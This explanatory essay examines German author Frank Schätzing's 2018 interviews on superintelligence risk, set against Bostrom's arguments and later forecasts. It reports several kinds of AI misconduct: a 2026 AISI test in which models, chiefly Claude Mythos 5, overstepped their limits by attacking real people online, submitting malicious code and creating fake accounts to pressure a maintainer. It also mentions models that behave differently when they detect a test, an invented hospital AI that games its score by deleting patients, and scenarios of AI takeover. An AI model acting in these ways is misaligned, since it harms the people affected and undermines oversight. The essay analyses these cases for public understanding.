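# Frank Schätzing's 2018 interviews and talk show appearances on the risk of superintelligence

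## Who is Frank Schätzing, and where did he speak about AI in 2018?

Frank Schätzing is a German thriller writer, born in Cologne in 1957. His novel *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* ("The Tyranny of the Butterfly"), published on 24 April 2018, is about an artificial intelligence (AI) that outgrows the people who built it. In interviews that year, he said he thought something similar could really happen. He had high hopes for AI, but said his greatest fear was a machine smarter than people that would not act in their interest. Only one of these interviews survives as a full transcript.

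### The author and the novel

Schätzing came to fiction from advertising. He studied communication, wrote copy for the agencies BMZ and DDB and co-founded a Cologne agency called Intevi, according to the short biography in Deutsche Telekom's *Frank Schätzing*. His first novel, published in 1995, was a murder story set in Cologne in 1206, and in a later one Bill Clinton faces assassination at a G8 summit in the same city. He became famous with *Der Schwarm* (*The Swarm*, 2004), in which a collective intelligence in the deep sea turns on humanity, so the AI novel was his second about a non-human mind. *The Swarm* sold more than 4.5 million copies. He did so much research for it that he turned the material into a separate non-fiction book, according to *Frank Schätzing creates an AI dystopia in latest thriller* (2018), a profile by Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The profile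 puts him in the tradition of Michael Crichton, the American author of scientific thrillers. He went to Silicon Valley for the AI novel, according to a report on one of his later talks by the local news site Allmendenetz. The novel has a bibliography at the back.

The book opens as a police case. Luther Opoku, sheriff of a sleepy gold-mining county in the Californian mountains, has to explain why a biologist fell into a gorge. According to BookBeat's blurb for *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings*, the trail leads to a lonely research site that belongs to Nordvisk Inc., a Silicon Valley technology company. In *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, the publisher Kiepenheuer & Witsch describes rival visionaries in the Valley racing to build the first "ultra-intelligent computer", which is supposed to solve humanity's major problems.

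In his 2018 review *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, the science writer Lars Jaeger described how the AI becomes a superintelligence, hides its powers from its makers for strategic reasons and takes over the advance of technology. It makes "gates" into parallel universes possible, and Opoku walks through one without knowing it. Arms dealers also travel between the universes, with cyborg dragonflies they have bred. In one of the book's scenarios, humanity comes to an end. Jaeger found the plot far-fetched and the physics wrong, because the story borrows the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, which rules out any causal interaction between the worlds. He recommended the novel anyway, for its picture of AI and of how fast technology was changing people's lives.

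None of this is evidence of what Schätzing himself believed. DW's profile draws at least a rough distinction between the author and his character. In its account, Schätzing uses the programmer Elmar Nordvisk to reflect on ideas about a technology that Schätzing himself is sceptical of.

The novel was an immediate bestseller. In its issue of 17 May, the book-trade weekly buchreport (2018) listed it at number one on the *Spiegel* hardcover fiction list, in its third week on the list. It was also the best-selling e-book of April in a ranking that excludes Amazon and Apple, although it had been on sale for only the last week of that month. The Belgian German-language broadcaster BRF said the book had been at number one ever since its release, but buchreport had it in second place the week before the 17 May issue.

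### What German readers had already heard about superintelligence

A *superintelligence* is a machine that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with his book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in German in 2014. A chess computer does not qualify, because it would also have to be better than people at research, engineering, planning and persuasion. Schätzing often talked about "self-awareness", by which he meant a machine's consciousness of itself. A superintelligence would not need this property, and a machine that had it could conceivably be quite unintelligent.

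*Self-improvement* means that an AI system redesigns itself, or designs its successor, to become more capable. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would beat people at intellectual tasks, including designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one again. Bostrom later expressed the speed of this process as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by the difficulty of each further improvement. Once the system supplies most of the effort, every gain adds to the effort available for the next, so progress accelerates unless improvements become harder to find at least as quickly as the effort grows. People who expect a sudden leap and people who expect gradual progress disagree mainly about whether improvements will become harder that quickly.

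The blurb for Schätzing's novel *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* on the retailer Galaxus's page begins with a shortened version of Good's argument, calling the first ultra-intelligent machine "the last invention that humanity will ever make". Good had written that it was the last invention people *need* ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Leaving out this condition makes his qualified hope sound like a prediction of humanity's end.

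That condition is roughly what researchers now call *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is difficult because the goal a machine actually has may differ from the one its makers had in mind. Bostrom's well-known example is a factory AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It is not hostile to people, but it converts everything within reach into paperclips because nobody gave it a reason to stop. Schätzing does not use the word alignment in the one full transcript of him speaking about AI, but he describes the idea when he talks about programming an AI to keep serving people even while it improves itself.

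An *existential danger* is a threat of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The second part would include a world in which people survive but live permanently under a machine they cannot correct, redirect or switch off. Reinhard Heil used nearly the same two-part definition when he introduced an interview with Karl Olsberg, another German novelist who writes about AI. Olsberg took up the subject before Schätzing, as BRF's presenter also remarked. Heil added that for a long time only science fiction dealt with uncontrollable AI, and that politicians and the media took it up mainly after chatbots such as ChatGPT became a success. That success came more than four years after Schätzing's novel.

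That is probably right for politics, but readers of newspapers and popular science had heard a good deal about the risk by 2018. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Jaeger mentioned Schätzing's novel alongside the warnings of Musk and Bill Gates. The cover copy of *Leben 3.0*, the German edition of a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, advertised a choice of futures. In one, AI seizes power and gets rid of humanity by methods that people do not even understand. In another, people keep a superintelligent AI as an "enslaved god" to make advanced technology for them. In a third, humanity stops technological progress by force and returns to life before it.

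According to the Frankfurter Buchmesse's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a list of new books on AI, nobody did more to shape the German press debate on the subject than Frank Schirrmacher, the late publisher of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The Süddeutsche Zeitung (2015) divided the debate into pessimists, who feared a takeover by machines, and optimists, who looked forward to the "singularity", the awakening of a synthetic mind. Early in 2018 the Federal Agency for Civic Education, a government body, devoted an issue of its magazine, APuZ (2018), to AI. In it, the computer scientist Raúl Rojas dismissed the idea of robots with feelings as unimaginable, the philosopher Thea Dorn replied that people had to think such visions through anyway, and another contributor asked whether smart machines would stay under human control.

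Other books about algorithms and digital society were also selling well in May, when Schätzing's novel led the *Spiegel* fiction list. Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which foresees algorithms that know people better than they know themselves, was in its 65th week on the non-fiction hardcover list, and Richard David Precht's book on work in a digital society was at number two. On the fiction list, Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand*, a satire about a country run by algorithms, was in its 34th week. Schätzing brought a very large readership to a discussion that had already begun, and an interviewer in 2018 could assume that the audience knew the basic fear.

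### The appearances

The first interview on record is one with *Stern*, a weekly news magazine. It must have appeared by 24 April 2018, the day the novel went on sale, because DW drew on it that day. In DW's few lines of English paraphrase, Schätzing remarks that prominent AI researchers were calling for state supervision of their field, and warns that the technology could improve life enormously or end in an irreversible disaster. DW does not quote him directly, and the interviewer's name and questions are unknown. The paraphrase is usable for the gist of what he said, but not as evidence of his exact wording.

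Schätzing also reportedly appeared on *Markus Lanz*, a late-evening talk show on the public television channel ZDF. No date, recording, transcript or press report of the episode has been found, so what he said is unknown.

At most, traces remain of what Schätzing said on other talk shows, on the radio and in newspapers. In a review, Jaeger praised him for plain speaking and quoted him as not believing a word Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, says, but did not mention where he had said it. He most likely said it that spring, since Zuckerberg had testified before the US Congress about the misuse of Facebook users' data two weeks before the novel appeared. The remark shows that Schätzing was discussing technology companies as well as machines, and less diplomatically than he did later in the year.

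About two weeks after publication, BRF broadcast a book tip read by the presenter Biggi Müller, which is easy to mistake for another interview. In summarizing the thriller, Müller said that Frank Schätzing predicts the end of humanity, the most dramatic statement in any of the coverage. In the interviews whose content is known, Schätzing made no such prediction and spoke of a risk, along with a good deal of hope.

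The fullest source is a video interview that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, recorded with him half a year later for a campaign called "Artificial intelligence. Everything OK?" Deutsche Telekom's *Interview with thriller author Frank Schätzing* (2018) is labelled "181015" in the company's archive, which suggests a date of 15 October 2018. In the campaign text, the company contrasted optimists, who hope that AI will solve every problem, with pessimists, who fear that it will take power, and asked which of them was right. The Süddeutsche Zeitung had drawn nearly the same division three years before.

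The interviewer, who is not named in the transcript, asked Schätzing five questions. He first had to complete two sentences, one about his biggest hope for AI and one about his biggest fear. He then spoke at more length about self-aware machines, the pace of technology and whether people would grow lazy once machines did their work. The running time is not given, but the transcript would take four or five minutes to read aloud, so this was a short clip, perhaps cut from something longer.

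The transcript has two weaknesses as evidence. It is in English and presumably a translation, which matters most for "self-awareness", since several German words could be translated that way. Deutsche Telekom also had a commercial interest in the public's trust in AI. It chose the questions, and on another page it titled the same interview *AI creates space for empathy*, which reflects his hope but omits his fear. Even so, the company printed his blunt, one-sentence answer to the question about fear. This transcript is much better evidence of his views on superintelligence than anything else from that year.

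### Afterwards

Schätzing was still speaking about AI in 2019, when he discussed technological progress with Miriam Meckel, then publisher of the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, at lit.COLOGNE, the literature festival in his home city. According to the announcement, reproduced on the book site LoveReading, they would discuss whether AI would extend, restrict or one day replace people. The speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau also offers a lecture by him on a future with AI, titled "Of Butterflies and Tyrants". His next bestseller, however, was about the climate. *Was, wenn wir einfach die Welt retten?* ("What if we just save the world?") reached the non-fiction bestseller list in 2021, according to lit.COLOGNE's *About Frank Schätzing*. In the climate talk that Allmendenetz covered, he told the audience not to let fear of catastrophe paralyse them and called for quick investment in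 promising technologies.

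## Why did he think a machine smarter than people could be dangerous?

Schätzing worried that the aims of a machine smarter than people could conflict with their own. He told Deutsche Telekom in October 2018 that the machine would have the upper hand in such a conflict. According to DW's paraphrase of his *Stern* interview, he also said that a disaster could be final. He did not give the full argument in either interview, so readers have to piece it together from both.

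### The argument, step by step

| Step | How firmly he put it | What he left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI becomes smarter than people | Part of his biggest fear, with no forecast | How it would happen |
| AI improves itself independently | Possible | Whether this would go quickly or slowly |
| AI becomes self-aware | Asserted: he was "convinced" of it, "at some point" | Why intelligence would bring consciousness with it |
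| Its aims clash with ours | Possible: the risk "remains" | Where the unwanted aims would come from |
| The machine has the advantage in a clash | Asserted, with a "surely" | What it could do that people could not stop |
| A disaster cannot be undone | Possible, in DW's paraphrase | Whether he meant extinction or a permanent loss of control |

He asserted only that machines will become self-aware and that they would have the advantage in a clash, and he gave no argument for either claim. In the same answer in which he said he was convinced that self-awareness would come, he called the self-aware machine a "remote vision". A person can be sure of something that is a long way off, so the word "convinced" on its own makes him sound more alarmed than he was.

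The machine's advantage is the easier of the two claims to defend. According to Field's Forbes Australia report *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same point in Toronto in November 2026. He compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The analogy leaves out a difference on which Schätzing's hopes rested. People design AI systems and can try to settle in advance what those systems will aim at, whereas five-year-olds do not design the adults around them.

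### Why he was hopeful anyway

Most of what he told Deutsche Telekom was optimistic. He said self-awareness "would not necessarily be a bad thing". He assumed "for the time being" that people would manage to program an AI to keep working in their interest even if it improved itself. He expected such a system to have ideas that people might not have, make everyday life easier, improve diagnoses and therapies, help run the financial system better and take over jobs that humans should no longer have to do.

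His biggest hope for AI was that it would leave people more time for their humanity. When the interviewer asked whether people would turn lazy, he disagreed, saying that today's society has more technology than any before it and is also the busiest. He thought people would find new things to do, and hoped they would spend more of their effort on empathy, on ending inequality and on a decent life for the ten billion people he expected to be alive in 2050.

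Schätzing is less confident about machines that are more independent. He assumes that a self-improving AI will work in our best interest, but he speaks only of a chance that people will be able to communicate with a self-aware one and that its aims will "at least not clash" with theirs. That is a more modest hope, because a machine could fulfill it without helping anyone.

He gave no reason for expecting the programming to hold, but Nick Bostrom's work contains one. A system pursuing a goal has reason to keep that goal when it redesigns itself, because a successor with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. Either a good or a bad goal could therefore survive many rounds of self-improvement, and by then the system might be capable enough to resist having a bad one corrected. Schätzing's assumption is reasonable only if people get the goal right early or keep the ability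 to change it later.

### Did he predict the end of humanity?

No interview found supports BRF's statement that Schätzing predicts the end of humanity. The next sentence in the BRF piece introduces the book's theme, a machine so intelligent that it surpasses its creator, and the piece later mentions a supercomputer that at some point regards humanity as a disruptive factor. The presenter, Biggi Müller, doesn't quote any interview.

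In the *Stern* interview, Schätzing described disaster as only one of two possible outcomes, and in October he said only that a clash of aims would leave us with "a problem". His publisher, Kiepenheuer & Witsch, had commercial reasons to dramatise, but it too said only that AI has the potential to improve our lives dramatically "or destroy us all". Schätzing could conceivably have said something stronger on *Markus Lanz*, but nothing in Müller's text refers to the programme. Müller probably presented the plot of his novel as a prediction.

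Much of the harm in Schätzing's novel comes from people who misuse a powerful technology. According to Jaeger, in the one scenario that ends humanity, AI has combined with quantum technology, genetic engineering and biotechnology into a military threat. Villains use the products of this research in the civil war in South Sudan, and others abuse the inventor's trust for money. Better laws against arms dealers would help with this kind of misuse, but they would do very little about the danger Schätzing described in the interviews, a machine whose own aims differ from ours.

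Jaeger thought Schätzing had captured a real feature of modern technology, that it produces results even experts cannot fully follow, and he connected this with the way the AI in the story hides its abilities. He also pointed to what he called a deep philosophical problem, whether a machine, however intelligent, can be aware of itself, and wrote that Schätzing's answer is yes. Jaeger, as a reviewer, inferred this from a work of fiction, but Schätzing confirmed it in the October interview.

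### Does the danger depend on self-awareness?

A machine does not need self-awareness to be dangerous, and Schätzing's argument is weakest where he suggests that it does. Judging by the transcript, self-awareness seems to have entered his argument through the interviewer's question. Schätzing at first described his biggest fear only in terms of the machine's capability and aims. The interviewer then asked whether he was afraid that the machine would dominate us if it developed self-awareness, and he answered in those terms.

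An invented example shows how a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. A hospital asks an AI system to shorten a waiting list of 1,000 names. The system's score is the number of names that have left the list after 20 working days, and no new patients join. The surgeons can treat 30 people a day, which gives a score of 600. If the system improves the timetable so they can treat 35, the score rises to 700. If it deletes every name on the first morning, the score is 1,000, but nobody gets an operation.

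A weak system that can only reschedule appointments does some good here. A more capable one that can edit the records finds that deleting names scores better. An even more capable system predicts that the staff will restore the names from a backup, so it records each deleted patient as having withdrawn. The patients do worse as the system becomes more capable, although it has no inner life and no ill will. The hospital could count only names that leave the list after treatment, but then the system might record treatments that never took place. Patching the score works only as long as the hospital can think of the loopholes before the system finds them.

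A really intelligent system would probably know what the hospital meant, but it might not be built to pursue it. Bostrom's case rests on this difference. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine what the ends are. In principle, then, almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent. This is a claim about what is possible, and showing that a harmful goal is likely requires a further premise about how people build these systems and how often the result differs from what they intended.

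Some philosophers deny that intelligence and goals are independent. They think a mind that understood enough would see what is morally right and therefore be motivated to do it. Bostrom replies that a machine might grasp every moral truth and still pursue something else. The disagreement depends on whether moral knowledge motivates by itself, which philosophers have debated about humans for centuries. It would be rash to rely heavily on the assumption that it does. Hinton firmly agreed with Bostrom in Toronto, where he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things.

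Perhaps self-awareness seems dangerous because we imagine that a conscious machine would want to live. Bostrom argues that even without consciousness, a system has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. More resources also help with most goals. Paul Christiano, a researcher who pioneered training AI on people's ratings of its answers, also left consciousness out when he defined an AI takeover in his Toronto lectures. Wells (2026) quotes the definition in *Driverless*: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. This is the full loss of control that Schätzing feared, but it does not require the machine to be self-aware.

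A more limited kind of self-knowledge does matter. A system may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems already do this, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). If Schätzing had meant this by the German word translated as "self-awareness", he would have had a better case for linking it to danger. In context, though, he seems to have meant a machine that becomes conscious of itself, and he said such a machine might be harmless or even friendly.

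### The sceptics, and what he could have replied

In his APuZ conversation with Thea Dorn, Raúl Rojas ruled out robots with feelings and called the whole discussion fantasy. He had worked on machine intelligence for 35 years, and his team had won championships with football-playing robots. He pointed out that a computer that has seen millions of pictures of cats can recognise a cat but cannot explain why it is one. He dismissed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's calculation that machines would overtake us once they had as many transistors as we have neurons. He also thought people were easily fooled. When small robots push cubes about at random, a heap eventually forms in the middle, and onlookers conclude that the robots are building a tower together.

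Schätzing could have granted most of this. Rojas's point about emotions is not reassuring, because the system in the hospital example causes harm without having any. Dorn came close to saying this in the same conversation, when she worried about hundreds of thousands of vehicles on the road that are indifferent to whether they have run someone over. Rojas answered that the builders are responsible and should work so carefully that dangerous situations never arise, using minimum distances, lower speeds and light materials. That is good engineering, but Rojas was counting on careful design much as Schätzing was counting on programming. In the cat example, a machine that cannot explain its results is less impressive, as Rojas thought, but it is also harder to check, which bothered Jaeger.

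When asked whether robots would ever be cleverer than people or break free of them, Rojas replied that it would not happen this century, at least. Schätzing had only said "at some point", so both could in theory be right, although Hinton now says that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. Rojas then quoted the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who advised pulling the plug if computers got too cheeky.

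The sceptics' most practical argument is that people could pull the plug, and it works for a machine in one room whose owner knows that something is wrong. Gibbs reports that Christiano described a harder case, in which an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. The public might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it, so people would argue about whether to pull the plug. No AI has done this to a government, so the scenario shows only that Zuse's remedy depends on people noticing and agreeing in time.

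Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems based in Austria, told *Profil* in *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) that she might be less sceptical if any of the prominent figures who warn about AI had ever given reasons for their claims. She finds some consequences of AI "apocalyptic" but does not believe that computers will soon wipe out humanity. Her objection applies directly to Schätzing, because nothing he is known to have said in 2018 answers it. *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, Heil's interview with Karl Olsberg, includes Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the experts who share the worry, but a list of names does not answer her objection either. Bostrom's argument partly answers it, and since 2026 there has also been a real case to examine.

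### Clashing aims in practice

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models to test how well AI agents could solve it. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. If the two counts cover the same runs, the other models together account for one case.

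The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how, in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The case resembles that of the hospital's deleted names, because nobody had given the model a goal that involved the maintainer, who was merely in the way of its task.

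The incident is relevant to Schätzing's claim that a machine's aims may clash with people's, but barely relevant to his claim that the machine would then win. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misunderstanding could explain the attacks by placing the model in simulated copies of the original challenge. They found that its grounds for thinking the people unreal were invalid, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Answering correctly about harm did not reliably stop it from causing harm, which is the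 gap between understanding and aims that Bostrom described. Models from other developers showed similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the newer models may be more aware that they are being evaluated. If training explains the improvement, that supports Schätzing's optimism, because people are learning to do what he assumed they would. If the models have mainly become better at recognising tests, their good conduct in tests is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

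Christiano's explanation of why such things happen starts with the training method he helped to invent, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Field reports that this gives the model an incentive to score well, which is not the same as an incentive to help. Both incentives lead to the same behaviour as long as people can judge the work, but not when a bad answer looks good, and more capable systems are better at producing such answers. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This is one expert's judgement, although he knows the method better than almost anyone and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

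Paul Christiano thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview with him. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, whereas Schätzing had assumed that people would have it ready beforehand.

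## How fast did he think AI was moving, and what did he want done?

Schätzing thought technology was advancing faster and faster and that society was failing to keep up. He gave no date for a machine smarter than people, and he said far more about what he hoped AI would do for us than about how to control it. The only record of his view on state supervision is a second-hand remark.

### "The exponent of progress"

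The Deutsche Telekom interviewer suggested that people might fear AI because they underestimate themselves. Schätzing replied that humans can do incredible things with technology, and that anyone who thinks back 200, 100 or even 50 years has to conclude that "the exponent of progress, of technological progress, is becoming steeper". The problem, he said, is that we are "incapable of following" our inventions "socially". He called them "homunculi", after the artificial little men of alchemy, and said they are basically superior to us, so we always lag behind and need time to adapt.

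This answer contains three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that technology grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every year. A bolder claim is that the factor itself is rising, which is what a steeper exponent literally means. The third is that laws, institutions and habits change more slowly than technology.

People easily confuse steady exponential growth with a rising growth rate. In the table, one technology improves 13-fold every year, while the other improves 13-fold, then 20-fold, then 30-fold.

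| Time from start | Steady rate | Rising rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 13 times better | 13 times better |
| 2 years | 169 times better | 260 times better |
| 3 years | 2,197 times better | 7,800 times better |

At the steady rate, the technology gains 12 units in the first year and 2,028 in the third. The yearly factor stays the same, but anyone living through this would say that progress was speeding up. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, steady growth is a straight line, and only a rising rate bends it upwards. Schätzing's comparison with the past does not show that the rate was rising.

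In an October 2017 lecture in Cologne, Schätzing's home city, the philosopher Vincent C. Müller explained why steady growth is so surprising. The printed version, *In 30 Schritten zum Mond?* ("To the Moon in 30 Steps?", Müller 2018), asks the reader to imagine walking with every step twice as long as the one before. Thirty steps are enough to reach the Moon, and the last one covers half the distance. Even people who can easily do the sum find this hard to believe.

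Schätzing was also talking about technology in general, and the case that its progress is accelerating is weak. The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that inventions such as electricity and the car changed American life more in the century before 1970 than anything has since. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. If so, chip density kept growing exponentially only because the industry kept adding researchers.

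### What experts expected at the time

In 2018 many AI researchers would have agreed with Schätzing that their field was accelerating. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, while 10% said the reverse. Many of the researchers had short careers, so their comparisons covered only a few years.

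The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, by about 2061. They expected AI to write a good school essay by 2026 and a bestseller by 2049. Chatbots such as ChatGPT could write the essay about three years earlier than forecast. When Grace and colleagues asked other participants about the automation of every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the combined forecast didn't reach a 50% chance for more than 120 years. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the researchers can hardly have had a firm date in mind.

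Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier asked several hundred experts when a machine would be able to do more or less every human job. The median estimate was a 50% chance by about 2040. Müller advised against relying much on such dates. In his experience, forecasts like these are usually for 25 to 30 years ahead, far enough away for people to imagine that somebody will have solved the open problems by then.

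Schätzing thought that faster computers and more data explained most of AI's recent success. A dollar bought about 1,000 times as much computation in 2017 as in 2000, an increase of roughly 1.5-fold a year. But he doubted that more of both would be enough to reach human-level AI. He quoted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared such hopes to an ape that climbs a tree and thinks it is on its way to the Moon.

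Anyone who extrapolates from computing speed, Müller argued, makes five assumptions, all of them doubtful:

- Intelligence can be measured on a single scale.
- AI can do without the science of how natural minds work.
- Computation is enough, without a body that interacts with the physical world.
- Current techniques will keep working as systems grow.
- A method that works in the laboratory will become a product that works outside it.

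He rejected the third outright but answered "perhaps" to the fourth. Since then, developers have scaled up machine learning, mostly without giving systems bodies and with little help from cognitive science, and the resulting models write software and prove theorems. This counts against Müller's doubts that AI could do intellectual work without a body or cognitive science. His caution about measuring intelligence on a single scale has held up better, because a system can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another.

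Müller thought that AI progress might not be slow, and that speed of thought alone could be dangerous. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had said that a fast-thinking dog is still a dog. Müller replied that if his dog thought massively faster than he did, he would be a little unsure whether he still had it under control.

Schätzing was vague about timing. If AI progress really is accelerating, his "remote vision" of a self-aware machine may be closer than it looks, but he didn't draw that conclusion.

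### Has AI sped up since?

The evidence for fast exponential progress in AI is now very strong. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At the pace of Müller's hardware figures, a 13-fold gain would take more than six years. This contrast does not prove that progress has sped up, because Epoch AI's figure also reflects better algorithms, while Müller's figures cover only hardware.

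In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost fell even faster than average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate of 13-fold a year. But this one example shows only that costs fall at different speeds for different tasks. Falling costs are also little help in predicting when AI will learn to do something that no system can do yet.

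Whether the rate is rising depends largely on how much AI contributes to AI research. Progress could speed up if AI can do the work of the extra researchers that Bloom and colleagues found the chip industry needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this has begun. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

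*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

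Different definitions don't explain the two-decade gap, because beating top experts at virtually all tasks is about as hard as beating very good professionals in every desk job. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the institute polled its panel in April and May, before some of the year's biggest advances. Its medians are also 21 and 24 years away, close to the distance that Müller said such forecasts tend to give regardless of the evidence. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on an estimate for a single company, but everyone will know within about two years whether it was right.

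By autumn 2026, German television was discussing whether AI was already superintelligent. The guests on the talk show *Markus Lanz* on 20 October were the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, Christoph Schell, who runs the robot maker KUKA, and the commentator Sascha Lobo. According to ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026), the show covered both AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and the uses of robots. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?", 2026) reported that Uszkoreit, Buyx and Lobo argued about the risks.

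Superintelligence, as usually defined, still does not exist. Even the AI Futures Project treats AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks as still to come.

According to Ewald's *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat rufen* (2026), Bill Gates had warned on American television that AI could cause events in which up to a billion people die. In the studio, Lobo said he could barely keep himself from gagging at this, and Lanz, the presenter, said it upset him enormously. But when Uszkoreit described how quickly the technology was developing, Lanz himself warned urgently of the consequences, according to Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht, muss Lanz sie unterbrechen* (2026).

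### Is society falling behind?

Schätzing's claim about adaptation was stronger because it does not require the rate of improvement to rise. If lawmakers always need three years to respond to a technology that improves 13-fold a year, the technology will be about 2,200 times better when their rules apply than when they studied it. That ratio stays the same for every new law if the rate is steady, and grows with each law if the rate rises.

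The European Union's AI Act is an example of such a delay. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. That is quick uptake for a technology that most of them had never tried four years earlier, but slow compared with a 13-fold yearly fall in costs. Low use doesn't necessarily show a lag, since some people may have tried the tools and found them of little help.

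On *Markus Lanz*, Schell complained instead that Germans talk much less about progress than about how to regulate it. Müller had made nearly the opposite complaint in Cologne nine years earlier, when he found Germany rather quiet on whether society even wanted what AI researchers were building. Both could be right about their own time, and Germany could still be late in making rules despite all the talk about them.

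Others have since taken up Schätzing's argument about lag. In Deutsche Telekom's *Wenn KI handeln darf, wird Ethik zur Betriebsfrage*, a paper on AI agents in companies, the philosopher Richard David Precht warns that society and politics are reacting too slowly. Telekom adds a practical reason for concern, since agents can now use a firm's data and systems independently.

### What he wanted from the technology

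Schätzing told Deutsche Telekom that AI was very welcome "assuming it relieves us of work that has so far kept us from succeeding". By succeeding he meant making progress on empathy and inequality, and he hoped people would have more time for that.

Schätzing's hope that AI will give people more free time conflicts with his reason for not fearing idleness, which is that today's society is the busiest ever despite all its technology. If earlier technology didn't give people more free time, there is little reason to expect the next one to. But his view of the past is too gloomy. Annual working hours per employee in Germany have fallen by about half since the late nineteenth century, so technology and political pressure together have given people more time.

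Schätzing said what he wanted people to do with the gains from AI, but not how they would come to share in them. Working hours fell in the past partly because of unions and laws, and a machine that does someone's job could leave that person with more leisure or with no wage.

### Did he want the state to supervise AI?

DW reports that Schätzing "pointed out" the researchers' demand for state supervision in his *Stern* interview, but not that he endorsed it. His warning of an irreversible disaster suggests some sympathy with the demand, and his distrust of Mark Zuckerberg makes it unlikely that he wanted to leave everything to the companies. In October he relied on good programming and did not mention the state, although nobody asked him about it.

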